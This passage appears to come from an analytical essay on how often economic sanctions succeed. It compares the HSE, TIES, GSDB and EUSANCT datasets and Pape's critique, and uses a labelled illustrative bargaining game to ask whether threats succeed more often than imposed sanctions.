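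Baldwin judges success by how far the sender achieves its goals, what the sanctions cost each side and how much each has at stake. Sanctions that cost the target nothing and change nothing would fail, and so would sanctions that cost the sender more than they are worth. Pape's earlier complaint that this standard makes failure impossible therefore goes too far, though the standard is still no use for counting concessions.

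The HSE team estimates that, of the 5 successes Pape accepts, all but the Nepal case cost the target little or nothing. Hufbauer refuses to measure success by the target's pain, because by that measure the sanctions on Iran and Russia would already have been huge successes in 2014.

Baldwin has a stronger point about the Second World War. Pape gives sanctions little credit for the Allied victory beyond the usual wartime blockade. Baldwin asks what would have happened if Germany and Japan had been free to buy American oil and war supplies. It is hard to believe this would have made no difference. His example shows that economic measures can matter greatly to a war, but it does not make the Allied victory a concession won by sanctions.

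### What changed between editions

Van Bergeijk and Siddiquee later criticised the HSE team for changing its coding between editions. Comparing two published tables shows how much the results by goal have changed. The 1990 figures come from Pape, and the later ones combine the two periods in Hufbauer's 2014 table.

| Goal | 1990 edition | 2014 table |
|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 17 of 51 (33%) | 23 of 46 (50%) |
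| Destabilisation, later "regime change and democratization" | 11 of 21 (52%) | 29 of 90 (32%) |
| Disrupting military adventures | 6 of 18 (33%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Impairing military potential | 2 of 10 (20%) | 10 of 32 (31%) |
| Other major change | 5 of 20 (25%) | 10 of 36 (28%) |
| All | 41 of 120 (34%) | 76 of 224 (34%) |

The overall success rate is the same, but the 1990 edition suggested that sanctions worked best for destabilising governments and only moderately well for modest demands. In the later table, modest demands have the highest success rate by a wide margin.

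New cases cannot explain all of this. The number of modest cases fell by 5 while the collection grew by 104 entries, so the team must have reclassified or dropped some old ones. Failures in the modest class fell from 34 to 23. If all 34 had stayed, the later success rate for modest demands would have been 40 percent (23 of 57) instead of 50. Many of the missing failures were probably human rights cases. The 1990 edition gave human rights as an example of a modest goal, and the later table has a much larger category that includes democratisation.

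The 1990 edition listed the Falklands case, Britain's freeze on Argentine assets, under the goal of disrupting a military adventure. The 2007 edition still counts the freeze as a success, but Hufbauer's table shows no success for that goal after 1969, so this case must also have moved to another goal.

The team also changed how it counted cases and described its scores. It counted the 1973 Arab oil embargo as one success in 1990 and as two in the 2007 edition. The 1990 scale described a contribution score of 3 as "modest", while the 2007 edition uses both that word and a stronger one. If the scorers had applied the stronger word strictly to the old cases, some borderline successes should have become failures.

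Taiwan's score, for example, probably should have changed between editions but did not. The 1985 edition scored the case as a success based on the events of 1976 and 1977. Pape notes that the 1990 edition mentioned the events of 1988 but kept the same coding.

Advice based on the dataset can also depend on the statistical method. In *Revisiting "Economic Sanctions Reconsidered"*, Drury (1998) reported problems in the original analysis that significantly affected its policy recommendations, and reanalysed the data with ordered logit, a method for ranked outcomes.

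### Facts, definitions and counterfactuals

Archives can settle the disputes that are about facts, such as whether Taiwan kept reprocessing fuel, whether the League imposed sanctions on Greece, and how much money Britain lost in the first week of November 1956. Where Pape has the facts right, the HSE scores should change even if one rejects his definitions.

The dispute over the 6 commercial cases is about definition, and so is the dispute over the American hostage crisis in Iran. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, as the United States had demanded. In return, Washington agreed to give back about $11.1 billion in frozen Iranian assets and barred American companies from seeking compensation. The HSE team counts this as a success, while Pape considers it a ransom that Iran extorted from the United States. They disagree about whether a country that imposes sanctions has won if it gives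 up so much in return.

Of the 35 cases that separate the two counts, 21 are cases that Pape attributed to force or left undecided. How to code them depends mainly on what the target would have done without the sanctions or without the military pressure. Documents can make one answer more likely, as they do in Rhodesia, but they cannot prove it, so a closer reading of the record has not ended the dispute.

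The 18 cases settled by force are poor precedents for a dispute in which the sender does not intend to use force or sponsor a coup, so it makes sense to leave them out of both the successes and the total. That leaves 22 HSE successes in 97 cases, or 23 percent. If Pape is also right that 8 other cases produced no real concession, the figure is 14 of 97, or 14 percent. This still counts the commercial and indeterminate cases as successes, and it covers demands of every size. Of the 23 successes that the HSE team claimed for goals more ambitious than a modest policy change, Pape accepted only India's pressure on Nepal.

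## What the newer datasets count and find

Pape and the HSE team disagreed mainly about why targets gave way. The newer datasets cover many more disputes, but most of their coders record only what the target did or what the sender announced, without scoring how much the sanctions contributed. Their success rates therefore involve fewer judgments about cause than the HSE figure of 34 percent, but they are also weaker evidence that sanctions produced the concessions.

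### How the TIES team found and coded its cases

The TIES project began because researchers had no data on sanctions that a sender threatened but never imposed. Morgan, Bapat and colleagues explain in *Initiation of Sanctions Cases, 1945-2005 (V.4.0)* that leaving these cases out may make sanctions look weaker than they are. The first version, released in late 2006, had 888 cases from 1971 to 2000. The 2014 version has 1,412 cases from 1945–2005, and the team has since posted corrections for a few coding errors.

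The team first searched news archives and indexes, including Lexis-Nexis, Keesing's and the index of the New York Times, for words such as "embargo", "asset freeze" and "aid cut". Researchers then investigated each candidate and summarized every case that seemed to qualify. Coders filled in the variables from these summaries and did more research where a summary was too thin. At each stage, two or more people did the same work on some cases so the team could check how far they agreed.

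The HSE team relied largely on English-language sources. The TIES team hired assistants who read many other languages and searched at length for obscure disputes. The United States is the main sender in just over 48 percent of TIES cases, compared with about 60 percent of HSE cases. Morgan and colleagues accept that their search may still have favoured American cases.

In TIES, a case opens when a sender threatens or imposes sanctions and makes a demand. The threat can be vague, as long as it identifies the offending behaviour and raises the possibility of sanctions. It can come from a head of government, an official or a single legislator, and a draft bill is enough. The dataset therefore includes some threats that the sender's government may never have intended to carry out.

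American law in effect threatens sanctions against any country that sponsors terrorists or explodes a nuclear device. TIES includes a case under such a law only if a country is violating the law when it passes or violates it later. Including every country would greatly overstate how well threats work, because each one that never did these things would count as a success. But the rule also means that TIES cannot show how many governments the laws deter.

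A case closes when the target changes its behaviour to the sender's satisfaction, when the sender lifts its sanctions, or when the sender clearly decides not to carry out a threat. If a threat disappears from the news, the team closes the case one year after the last report. For example, if a threat was last reported on 15 April 2001, its case would close on 15 April 2002, and a new threat a month after that would open a new case.

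This rule can affect the success rate. If a government made the same threat every 13 months for five years, TIES would count five cases. If the target gave way after the fifth threat, TIES would show four cases without a concession and one with, whereas the HSE team might well record a single success.

Each case has only one target. When the United States and Canada imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan over nuclear proliferation, the team recorded two cases, one for each target. Several senders can share a case if they coordinate or make identical demands.

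Coders record the final outcome as one of ten codes or as "unknown". The codes cover five outcomes (partial acquiescence, complete acquiescence, settlement, stalemate and capitulation), each with one code for cases that ended at the threat stage and another for cases in which sanctions took effect. None of the coding manual's 39 items measures how much the threat or the sanctions contributed to the outcome. The word "acquiescence" implies that the target was responding to the sender, but coders, unlike Pape, do not have to rule out other explanations.

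### What kinds of dispute TIES contains

Senders imposed sanctions in 845 of the 1,412 cases, or 60 percent, and only threatened them in the other 567. Trade disputes make up 48 percent of all cases. The team counts tariffs as sanctions, as well as trade restrictions that the World Trade Organization (WTO) has authorised a country to impose after it won a complaint.

Trade disputes probably explain why the most frequent targets are large trading economies. The United States is targeted most often, in 103 cases, followed by Japan, South Korea, China and the European Union. China is the target in 3.2 percent of cases, or about 45. Canada is the second most frequent sender, with 112 cases, and Russia and the United Kingdom have 38 each.

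Among these disputes, those with a known end date lasted 2.4 years on average, compared with 6.4 years in the HSE dataset, and 49 percent ended within a year. Morgan and colleagues say the average is lower because they included threats, economic disputes and cases that attracted little attention. The average would be higher if it included unfinished cases, some of which have lasted for decades.

One American campaign accounts for 71 cases in TIES, because the dataset counts each target as a separate case. After the International Criminal Court (ICC) was created, the United States threatened governments that had joined it with sanctions unless they signed treaties exempting Americans from prosecution. These threats make up 5 percent of all TIES cases and 38 percent of its non-trade cases from 2000 to 2005.

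By a rough calculation, removing the ICC cases would lower the share of all cases in which targets acquiesced from 27 to 23 percent if all 71 governments had acquiesced, and raise it to 29 percent if none had. The campaign therefore has only a moderate effect on the overall rate, but it could have a large effect on rates calculated for threats alone or for non-trade disputes after 2000.

Mixing trade and non-trade cases is a more serious problem. Morgan and colleagues do not publish separate success rates for the two groups, so a reader who wants a base rate for political disputes would have to remove the trade cases and recalculate.

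### Three ways to count successes in TIES

Morgan and colleagues use three definitions of success and calculate each rate twice, once for all cases and once for the 1,024 cases with a known final outcome.

| Definition of success | Successes | Share of all 1,412 cases | Share of 1,024 cases with a known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target acquiesced, partly or fully | 384 | 27.2% | 37.5% |
| Target acquiesced or the sides negotiated a settlement | 576 | 40.8% | 56.3% |
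| Sender scored higher than target on the settlement scale | 454 | 32.2% | 44% |

The first definition is closest to what this literature usually means by a concession. The second adds the 192 negotiated settlements, which should be left out when estimating the chance that a target will give in, though there is good reason to include them when estimating the chance that two governments will reach a deal. Of the 576 successes under this broader definition, 262 came at the threat stage.

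The third definition uses two scores that coders gave to each settlement, one for how well the sender did and one for how well the target did. Both scores run from 0 (the worst possible outcome) to 10 (the best). A case counts as a success if the sender's score is higher than the target's.

Coders often disagreed about the scores, but across the sample their agreement on which side came out ahead was very high. In an example from Morgan and colleagues, one coder might score a case 8 for the sender and 6 for the target while another scores it 4 and 3, so both put the sender ahead.

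This pattern probably arises because the coding manual describes only the two ends of the scale, so each coder has to decide what a 4 or an 8 means. A stricter coder will tend to give both sides lower scores. Comparing two scores from the same coder largely cancels out these differences in strictness.

This makes the comparison more reliable than either score but discards information about the size of the concession. A researcher cannot safely average the senders' scores and conclude that sanctions deliver, say, 60 percent of what senders ask for. A sender can also get rather little and still count as successful. In the example, the second coder thought the sender achieved less than half of the best possible outcome, but the case would still count as a success because the target did worse.

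Counting every settlement as a success also seems generous, given the scores. If the sender came out ahead in every case of acquiescence and in no stalemate, it must have come out ahead in 70 of the 192 settlements, or 36 percent. Morgan and colleagues do not publish the breakdown needed to check this, so the figure is only a rough guide.

The two denominators differ by the 388 cases without a known outcome. Morgan and colleagues say that cases without an end date were typically low-profile economic disputes that newspapers stopped covering, so some of the 388 were probably of this kind. A few of these may have ended in a quiet concession. If all 388 targets had acquiesced, the strict rate would be 55 percent instead of 27, but the true rate is very unlikely to be close to 55.

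### The Global Sanctions Data Base

The GSDB is larger and more recent than TIES, and its compilers designed it partly to study how sanctions affect trade. The papers introducing its releases share the title *The Global Sanctions Data Base*. The first release (Felbermayr, Kirilakha and colleagues, 2020) has 729 cases from 1950 to 2016, the third (Syropoulos, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2022) has 1,325, and the fourth (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025) has 1,547 cases up to 2023.

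The GSDB draws on UN Security Council resolutions, US executive orders, decisions of the Council of the European Union, newspapers and history books. Its compilers also check their list against the HSE dataset, TIES and other collections, so the GSDB is not an independent test of the older datasets' findings.

The GSDB defines sanctions differently from TIES. It leaves out threats, ordinary tariffs, trade restrictions authorised by the WTO, and unofficial boycotts, which China has often used against its trading partners. In the dispute over Andrew Brunson, for example, TIES coders could have counted the higher American tariffs on Turkish steel, but GSDB coders would not have. The GSDB does include measures meant to punish a violation of international norms, even if the sender makes no specific demand.

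IAI, an Italian institute for international affairs, argued in 2026 that leaving out threats and counting only imposed sanctions makes the policy's record look weaker than it is, because the best outcome for the sender is to win the concession with a threat alone.

A GSDB case usually corresponds to an official document or a set of news reports, so one long dispute can produce many cases. The compilers first recorded 99 cases against Russia between late February and early May 2022. They then merged cases with the same sender, target and year, which reduced 196 entries across the database to 53. Yalcin and colleagues warn that more cases do not mean proportionally more economic impact.

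The compilers assess success separately for each of the sender's stated goals, classifying it as totally achieved, partly achieved, settled by negotiation, failed or still being pursued. The counts in Felbermayr and colleagues' 2024 review add up to 2,147 goals for the 1,547 cases, or about 1.4 goals per case. A sanction with three goals therefore counts three times as much in the outcome figures as a sanction with one.

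The clearest overall figures come from an earlier version of the dataset, with about 1,100 cases. In the New York Times article *Boycotts, Not Bombs*, Koeze (2022) reported that senders had at least partly achieved about half of their stated goals and completely achieved about 35 percent. EXEL Magazine, describing the same team's work, gives a success rate of 30 to 50 percent.

These figures are shares of senders' goals, not of sanctions cases, and a sender with two goals may achieve one and fail at the other. Koeze also does not say whether the total includes goals that senders were still pursuing. For human rights sanctions in the fourth release, excluding those goals raises the success rate from about 40 to 67 percent.

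### When the sender reports its own success

The GSDB compilers judge outcomes from official statements or indirect confirmation in news releases. Syropoulos and colleagues call these assessments "highly subjective and possibly biased". They note that governments often state their objectives vaguely and may have reason to claim falsely that their sanctions worked.

Such a declaration can let a government end sanctions without admitting that they failed. Suppose a government wants to lift a trade ban because its own exporters are losing money. It announces that the target has made enough progress, even though the target has changed very little. Pape would call the ban a failure, but a GSDB coder who relies on the announcement could record a partial or even a total success.

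TIES has some of this problem too, since a case can close when the target has satisfied the sender. But TIES coders work from a researched summary of the dispute and have a separate code for a sender that capitulates. They should find it easier to catch a false declaration of success, if the news reports describe what the target actually did.

Senders that are unwilling to admit failure can also keep their sanctions in place, and such cases are classified as "ongoing" rather than as failures. This may be one reason Felbermayr and colleagues found in 2020 that almost no recent sanctions had been classified as unsuccessful. Until the mid-1960s, almost 50 percent of all sanctions were classified as failures and 20 to 30 percent as total successes.

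About 600 sanctions were still in force in 2023, so nearly two in five of the cases in the database were unfinished. Yalcin and colleagues report that the number in force grew by 31 percent in 2021, 25 percent in 2022 and 23 percent in 2023, roughly doubling in three years. They attribute the growth both to new sanctions and to governments lifting very few old ones.

*International Sanctions Termination, 1990–2018* introduces another dataset, IST, with 399 cases that were in force in 1990 or began later. Senders had lifted more than 73 percent of them by 2018. The earlier remark that governments seldom lift sanctions can also be true, because most of the sanctions now in force are recent. The IST figure cannot serve as a success rate, because senders can lift sanctions without winning a concession.

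Unfinished cases also make trends hard to interpret. Felbermayr and colleagues reported in 2020 that the success rate rose from the mid-1960s until 1995 and then dropped sharply. Syropoulos and colleagues, using the third release, found that it rose until 2016 and then fell sharply. They suggest that social and political unrest may explain the fall.

The third release has almost 600 more cases than the first, which may be why the peak moved by two decades. In both releases, the fall comes in years when many sanctions had no outcome yet, so at least part of it may disappear as those cases end. Neither chart is good evidence that sanctions have recently stopped working.

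### EUSANCT and the three largest senders

EUSANCT, a smaller dataset, covers sanctions threatened or imposed by the European Union, the United Nations and the United States. Weber and Schneider (2022) describe its 326 cases from 1989 to 2015 in *Post-Cold War sanctioning by the EU, the UN, and the US*. They built the dataset by merging, correcting and updating TIES, the HSE dataset and a collection from the German research institute GIGA.

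Their codebook, *EUSANCT Dataset* (2020), keeps many TIES rules, including the one that closes a case a year after the last threat. It records dates and outcomes separately for each of the three senders, which helps when one lifts its sanctions before the others. Its list of issues drops the TIES category for trade practices and adds military coups and fraudulent elections. EUSANCT also includes the HSE measure of effectiveness, so researchers can apply HSE and TIES definitions of success to the same cases.

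The project's published rates are for imposed sanctions. According to the University of Konstanz's *European Union sanctions take effect*, almost two-thirds of the 81 sanctions the EU imposed achieved their goals in full or in part, compared with 41 percent of American sanctions. The two groups overlap because the EU and the United States sometimes acted together.

The difference in rates could reflect which disputes reach the stage of imposed sanctions, rather than the EU being better at using them. Weber argues in his doctoral dissertation that American threats are more credible because a president can impose sanctions by executive order. If targets willing to give way do so when Washington threatens them, it will end up imposing sanctions on more stubborn governments.

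Weber and Schneider also find that the overall success of sanctions did not grow between 1989 and 2015. This conflicts with the third GSDB release, in which success rises until 2016, but not with the first, in which it falls after 1995. EUSANCT covers only three senders and includes threats, so the datasets measure somewhat different things, but their disagreement is a good reason not to base a forecast on any trend.

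### Comparing the datasets

Under broad definitions of success, the rate is roughly half in three datasets. In the HSE dataset, senders got at least part of what they wanted in 54 percent of observations, regardless of whether the sanctions had helped. The highest rate in TIES is 56 percent, and senders in GSDB at least partly achieved about half of their goals.

This agreement is weaker than it looks. The datasets share many cases, and unfinished cases count as failures in the HSE figure but are left out of the TIES figure. The TIES figure also includes threats and trade disputes, which are rare in the HSE dataset.

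Even so, the newer figures do not refute the HSE rate of 34 percent. Hufbauer and colleagues got that rate after rejecting 37 percent of their positive outcomes based on the contribution score. TIES and the GSDB have no comparable step. If the same share of TIES concessions had happened for other reasons, the strict rate would fall from 37.5 to about 24 percent of cases with a known outcome, and from 27.2 to about 17 percent of all cases.

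That adjustment is speculative. A concession may be easier to connect to a threat in a trade dispute than in a war or a coup, so the right reduction for TIES could be smaller. But the unadjusted TIES and GSDB rates are probably too high as estimates of how often sanctions cause concessions.

The table sets these datasets beside Pape's recount of the 1990 HSE edition.

| Dataset | Years | Cases | Threats without sanctions? | Trade disputes? | Who judges success | Success rate |
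|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSE, 2007 edition | 1914–2000 | 174 cases, 204 observations | Few (11 observations) | Mostly excluded | The compilers, who score both the outcome and the contribution of sanctions | 34% |
| Pape's recount of HSE | 1914–1990 | 115 | Few | Not counted as successes | Pape, who requires that no other explanation be more credible | 4% |
| TIES | 1945–2005 | 1,412 | Yes (567) | Yes (672) | Project coders, from researched case summaries | 27 to 56%, depending on the definition and on unknown outcomes |
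| EUSANCT | 1989–2015 | 326 | Yes | No separate category | Project coders, with TIES and HSE measures | Almost two-thirds for the EU and 41% for the US, imposed sanctions only |
| GSDB | 1950–2023 | 1,547 | No | Tariffs and WTO-authorised measures excluded | The compilers, from official statements and news releases | About half of goals at least partly achieved and 35% fully, in the version with about 1,100 cases |

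## Whether threats succeed more often than imposed sanctions

Several theorists expect sanctions to succeed most often at the threat stage, before senders impose them. If they are right, any success rate based on imposed sanctions, including the HSE team's 34 percent, comes from the disputes in which sanctions were least likely to work. In TIES, disputes that ended with a threat have a higher success rate than disputes that reached sanctions. Whether this means that threats work better depends on how one counts failed threats.

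### The selection argument as a game

*Talking to the Hand* (Morgan and Kobayashi 2021) sets out the argument as a game that Morgan and Anne Miers devised in 1999. The game begins after the sender has threatened sanctions, when the target can yield or hold out. If it holds out, the sender can back down or impose sanctions. If the sender imposes them, the target chooses again, and a weak target would yield while a tough one would hold out.

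The payoffs below are invented. Winning the dispute is worth 10 to the sender. Brief sanctions cost the sender 2 and the target 4. Lasting sanctions cost the sender 4 and the target 20. Keeping its policy is worth 6 to a weak target and 30 to a tough one.

| Outcome | Sender | Weak target | Tough target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target yields to the threat | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Target holds out and sender backs down | 0 | 6 | 30 |
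| Sender imposes sanctions and target yields | 8 | −4 | −4 |
| Sender imposes sanctions and target stands firm | −4 | −14 | 10 |

Under sanctions, a weak target yields because yielding gives it −4 and holding out gives it −14. A sender that knows the target is weak will therefore impose sanctions if the target resists the threat, since it gets 8 by imposing them and 0 by backing down. The weak target can foresee this, so it yields to the threat and gets 0 instead of −4.

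A tough target stands firm under sanctions, which would leave the sender with −4. A sender that knows its target is tough would back down, so it has no reason to make the threat. If both sides know all the payoffs, every threat works and nobody imposes sanctions.

### Why senders impose sanctions at all

Governments do impose sanctions, so theorists have to add something to the game to explain why. *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner 2003) describes three additions from James Fearon's work on why states fight wars that a bargain could have avoided.

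One explanation is private information. Suppose half of all targets are weak, but the sender cannot tell which. If weak targets always yielded to threats, only tough targets would hold out, so the sender would always back down when a target resisted. Weak targets would then do better by holding out. But if they always held out, half of the targets resisting would be weak. The sender would then gain on average by imposing sanctions, so weak targets would do better by yielding.

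The stable result lies in between. Each side mixes its choices so that the other gains nothing by switching. If p is the share of weak targets, the two probabilities are:

- weak target holds out: (1 − p) × L ÷ (p × G), where L is the sender's loss if the target stands firm (4) and G is its gain if the target yields under sanctions (8)
- sender imposes sanctions on a target that holds out: t ÷ (t + k), where t is what keeping its policy is worth to a weak target (6) and k is the cost to it of brief sanctions (4).

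With these payoffs, weak targets hold out half the time and the sender carries out 60 percent of the threats that targets resist. Out of 100 threats, 25 succeed immediately. The other 75 targets, 25 weak and 50 tough, hold out. The sender backs down against 30 of them and imposes sanctions on the other 45. Of those 45, 15 yield and 30 still hold out.

Imposed sanctions succeed in 15 of 45 cases, or 33 percent, although half of all the targets were weak. The selection effect explains the low rate: some weak targets have already yielded to threats, so tough ones make up two-thirds of the cases that reach sanctions. A researcher who saw only those cases would miss the 25 of the sender's 40 successes that came from threats alone. If the sender stopped imposing sanctions because they usually fail, weak targets would stop yielding to its threats.

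The other two additions are issues that the parties cannot divide and bargains that they cannot trust each other to keep. A prisoner's release, for example, cannot be split the way a tariff can. Drezner's own model combines the two additions and does not rely on private information. A target that expects many more disputes with the sender may refuse even a small demand, because conceding now would weaken its position in later disputes. If the demand is also indivisible, the sender imposes sanctions and a long deadlock follows.

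Some scholars argue that governments impose sanctions to punish wrongdoing, or to satisfy voters and interest groups, even when they expect no concession. A threat alone would not serve those purposes, so these theories give no reason to expect threats to win more concessions than imposed sanctions do.

### Drezner's test on trade, labour and the environment

To test the selection argument, Drezner needed records of threats that had worked, but the HSE dataset had very few. Only 5 of the 116 cases in its 1990 edition ended at the threat stage. The HSE team coded 4 of those 5 as complete successes. That fits the argument, but 5 cases prove little, and one of them, the League of Nations and Greece, is a doubtful entry.

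Drezner found better records of threats in American disputes over trade barriers, labour standards and environmental protection. US law sets formal procedures for threatening sanctions there, so threats are publicly recorded even when the target gives way. The trade cases, from 1975 to 1994, come from Section 301, the law that lets Washington retaliate against foreign trade barriers. In the labour cases, the United States threatened to withdraw tariff preferences from developing countries. Other researchers had already coded the outcomes for their own purposes, and they counted a concession as significant only if the target kept its promise.

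The last column of the table, calculated from Drezner's counts, shows successes at the threat stage as a share of all disputes, including those in which the threat failed and the United States then imposed sanctions.

| Subject of dispute | Success rate, threat only | Success rate, sanctions imposed | Threats that succeeded, out of all disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 40 of 71 (56%) | 5 of 15 (33%) | 40 of 86 (47%) |
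| Labour standards | 15 of 26 (58%) | 0 of 7 (0%) | 15 of 33 (45%) |
| Environment | 35 of 38 (92%) | 20 of 38 (53%) | 35 of 76 (46%) |
| All | 90 of 135 (67%) | 25 of 60 (42%) | 90 of 195 (46%) |

Overall, disputes that ended with a threat succeeded far more often than those that reached sanctions, and the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence is weaker within two of the three groups. The difference in the trade cases falls just short of the loosest conventional threshold for statistical significance, and the labour result is based on only 7 imposed sanctions.

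The 92 percent success rate for environmental threats overstates how well they worked. The United States imposed sanctions in half of the environmental disputes, so most of its failed threats were counted as imposed sanctions instead. Measured against all disputes, environmental threats did no better than other threats. Many targets of environmental sanctions gave way within days, apparently because they had thought Washington was bluffing, much like the weak targets in the game that hold out and then yield.

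Pape and others would object that commercial and regulatory disputes are a different kind of conflict, with lower stakes and no prospect of war. Drezner replies that most HSE cases also involve modest demands, that an order to rewrite domestic law is a political demand, and that at least six statistical studies found no sign that military threats help sanctions succeed. He adds that higher stakes would lower the success rates of both threats and imposed sanctions without changing which succeeds more often.

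That last reply is reasonable if the same strategic model applies to security disputes, but it supports only the comparison between threats and imposed sanctions. The rates of 67 and 42 percent come from disputes over issues such as fishing methods and import barriers, so they are not suitable base rates for a dispute over military technology.

Drezner has only suggestive evidence for political disputes. The institute that publishes the HSE dataset listed 5 cases of Russian sanctions in the 1990s, with a 40 percent success rate. He searched the same years, included threats, and found 39 cases with a 59 percent success rate. He also names individual successes, such as an American threat in early 2001 to withdraw aid from Yugoslavia, which he says forced the government to arrest Slobodan Milosevic.

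### Success by stage in TIES

The TIES data allow a much larger comparison. Counting settlements as successes, Morgan and colleagues find that 262 of the 567 cases that ended at the threat stage succeeded (46 percent), compared with 314 of the 845 in which sanctions were imposed (37 percent).

The 46 percent overstates the chance that a threat will work because it leaves out every threat that failed and led to sanctions. Those cases are counted among the 845. If senders had threatened sanctions first in all 845, there would have been 1,412 threats, and only 262 of them, or 19 percent, would have succeeded before sanctions took effect.

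But senders did not always threaten first, or at least the coders did not always find a threat. TIES records a threat in 74.6 percent of the 1,412 cases, or about 1,053, according to *Success of economic sanctions threats* (Walentek, Broere and colleagues, 2021). The success rate for recorded threats is therefore 262 out of 1,053, or 25 percent.

| Question | Successes | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
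| How often did a recorded threat succeed before any sanction took effect? | 262 | about 1,053 | 25% |
| What would that rate be if a threat had preceded every sanction? | 262 | 1,412 | 19% |
| How often did the sender succeed in disputes that ended at the threat stage? | 262 | 567 | 46% |
| How often did the sender succeed after imposing sanctions? | 314 | 845 | 37% |

A government deciding whether to make a threat should start from about 25 percent, because it does not yet know whether the dispute will end without sanctions. For sanctions already in force, such as the chip controls, the better starting point in TIES is 37 percent. The 46 percent figure applies only to disputes known to have ended without sanctions, so it is little use for forecasting.

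It is also a poor test of the selection argument, because it depends on how often senders bluff. In the invented game, 25 of the 55 disputes that ended at the threat stage were successes, or 45 percent. If the sender had backed down against 60 of the 75 targets that held out, instead of 30, the rate would have been 25 of 85, or 29 percent. That is below the 33 percent for imposed sanctions, even though the same number of targets yielded to the threat.

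Morgan and Kobayashi follow a smaller group of TIES cases through each stage. They drop cases with missing data and count full or partial acquiescence as success, but not settlements. Of 625 threats, 134 succeeded, or 21 percent. Senders then imposed sanctions in 285 of the remaining 491 cases, and 93 of the 285, or 33 percent, succeeded.

By this count, a threat is less likely to succeed than a sanction that follows a failed threat. But the 93 targets that yielded under sanctions had all faced a threat first, so the lower rate does not make threats the weaker tool. Of the 625 threats, 227, or 36 percent, eventually led to a concession, and 59 percent of these concessions came before any sanctions were imposed. For a government prepared to carry out its threat at least some of the time, 36 percent is the relevant success rate.

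Threats succeeded in 134 of the 340 cases that ended at the threat stage, or 39 percent, compared with 33 percent for imposed sanctions. In samples this small, the gap could be due to chance.

### Threats and outcomes missing from the record

Threats succeed in 46 percent of cases and imposed sanctions in 37 percent, but both rates count the 388 cases with no final outcome in TIES as failures. Excluding those cases could reverse the order. Morgan and colleagues do not report how many of them had reached sanctions. If they divide between threats and sanctions in the same proportion as the other cases, excluding them gives success rates of 64 percent for threats and 51 percent for imposed sanctions. If fewer than about 101 of them ended at the threat stage, excluding them gives imposed sanctions the higher rate.

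That is quite possible, because TIES closes a lapsed threat after a year, whereas sanctions can stay unfinished for decades.

The American campaign over the International Criminal Court, which accounts for 71 TIES cases, is another reason for caution. If all 71 ended at the threat stage, the success rate for the other threat-only cases is between 39 percent (if every target in the campaign gave way) and 53 percent (if none did). The lower figure is still slightly above the 37 percent for imposed sanctions, but it would mean that most of the advantage of threats came from this one campaign.

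Secret threats are harder to account for. Drezner notes that both governments often have reasons to keep a threat private. A target does not want to be seen giving way, and a sender may want to spare an ally embarrassment or hide its own retreat. In TIES, about 359 cases of imposed sanctions have no recorded threat. Morgan and Kobayashi think the senders in many of these cases probably made private threats, or public ones that the coders missed.

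Adding those failed threats would push the success rate from 25 towards 19 percent. But TIES also misses private threats that worked, because no sanctions followed for researchers to notice. Nobody knows how many there were. If all 359 sanctions did follow a private threat, the true rate would still be 25 percent if TIES had missed about 120 private successes and no other private failures.

In some disputes, the sender never makes a threat. Drezner notes that senders may keep quiet when they expect to fail, which would make threats look more successful than they would if senders used them more freely. Potential targets may also avoid provoking the sender, which would hide cases where the prospect of sanctions worked without a threat.

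Both samples also include many trade disputes, which is a problem because Morgan and Kobayashi did not publish a separate success rate for threats in political disputes. They repeated their statistical tests without trade cases and reached similar conclusions, but those tests concerned what makes threats and sanctions succeed, not how often they do.

### Tests of the theory behind the argument

Nooruddin (2002), in *Modeling Selection Bias in Studies of Sanctions Efficacy*, tried to measure the selection effect with HSE data on American sanctions since 1945. He used two linked equations, one for whether the United States imposed sanctions on a country in a given year and one for whether the sanctions succeeded. The estimated correlation between the unmeasured factors in the two equations was −0.85, so unmeasured factors that made Washington more likely to impose sanctions also tended to make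 the sanctions fail.

He also found that the United States was less likely to sanction countries that did a larger share of their trade with it. These countries may have yielded to threats, as the selection argument predicts. Nooruddin acknowledges that Washington may also have been reluctant to punish valuable trading partners.

Drezner objects that the study's model has no threat stage, so it cannot show that the missing successes happened at that stage. He also objects that the study conflates failure with duration. Nooruddin splits each case into years and counts a success only in the final year, so a sanction that works in its tenth year appears as nine failures and one success. The embargo on Cuba adds a failure every year.

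Both objections are sound. The model also compares sanctioned countries with every other country in every year, including countries that had no dispute with the United States. The negative correlation is what we would expect if the selection argument were right, but it is weak evidence that targets were yielding to threats.

Morgan and Kobayashi used TIES to test the model more directly. The model assumes that senders and targets weigh each other's costs and stakes. The table compares its main predictions with the results.

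| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Threats succeed more often when sanctions would cost the sender little | Supported at first, but not statistically significant after adding controls |
| Threats succeed more often when the issue matters more to the sender | The opposite |
| Senders carry out threats more often when sanctions would cost the target little | The opposite |
| Senders carry out threats more often when the issue matters more to a weak target | No clear relationship |
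| Imposed sanctions succeed more often when they cost the sender a lot | No support |
| Imposed sanctions succeed more often when the issue matters less to the sender | No consistent support |

The game's third prediction is that a sender will back down if a target holds out against a threat of very costly sanctions, because the sender should conclude that the target is tough. In practice, senders were more likely to impose sanctions that they expected to hurt.

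Morgan and Kobayashi conclude that the bargaining model, which Morgan helped to create, correctly predicts that threats matter but has the wrong mechanism. They suggest that it is wrong about what sanctions cost. A government imposes sanctions by passing laws that bind its own companies, and those companies and their foreign partners then look for other customers, find ways around the law or close down. The target bears the cost of adjusting once, so sanctions that stop $3 million of trade a year do not cost it $3 million every year until it yields. After it has adjusted, it may gain very little by yielding.

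This would give threats a different advantage over sanctions. A target might rather yield than pay to adjust to sanctions, but hold out because it hopes the sender will enforce them poorly. If enforcement is strict, the target pays to adjust and then has little reason to yield. Morgan and Miers assume in their model that no such targets exist. Morgan and Kobayashi suspect that they are common, though their study does not measure adjustment costs.

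To test the second prediction, they needed to know how much a sender cared about an issue. They could not observe this, so they assumed that senders cared most about military action, territory and weapons supplies to third parties. They also put all three on their list of issues that matter greatly to targets. Threats over these issues may therefore have failed because the targets cared so much, in which case the result is little evidence about the effect of the sender's stake. The finding on costly sanctions does not depend on this measure and is harder to dismiss.

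### Which threats work

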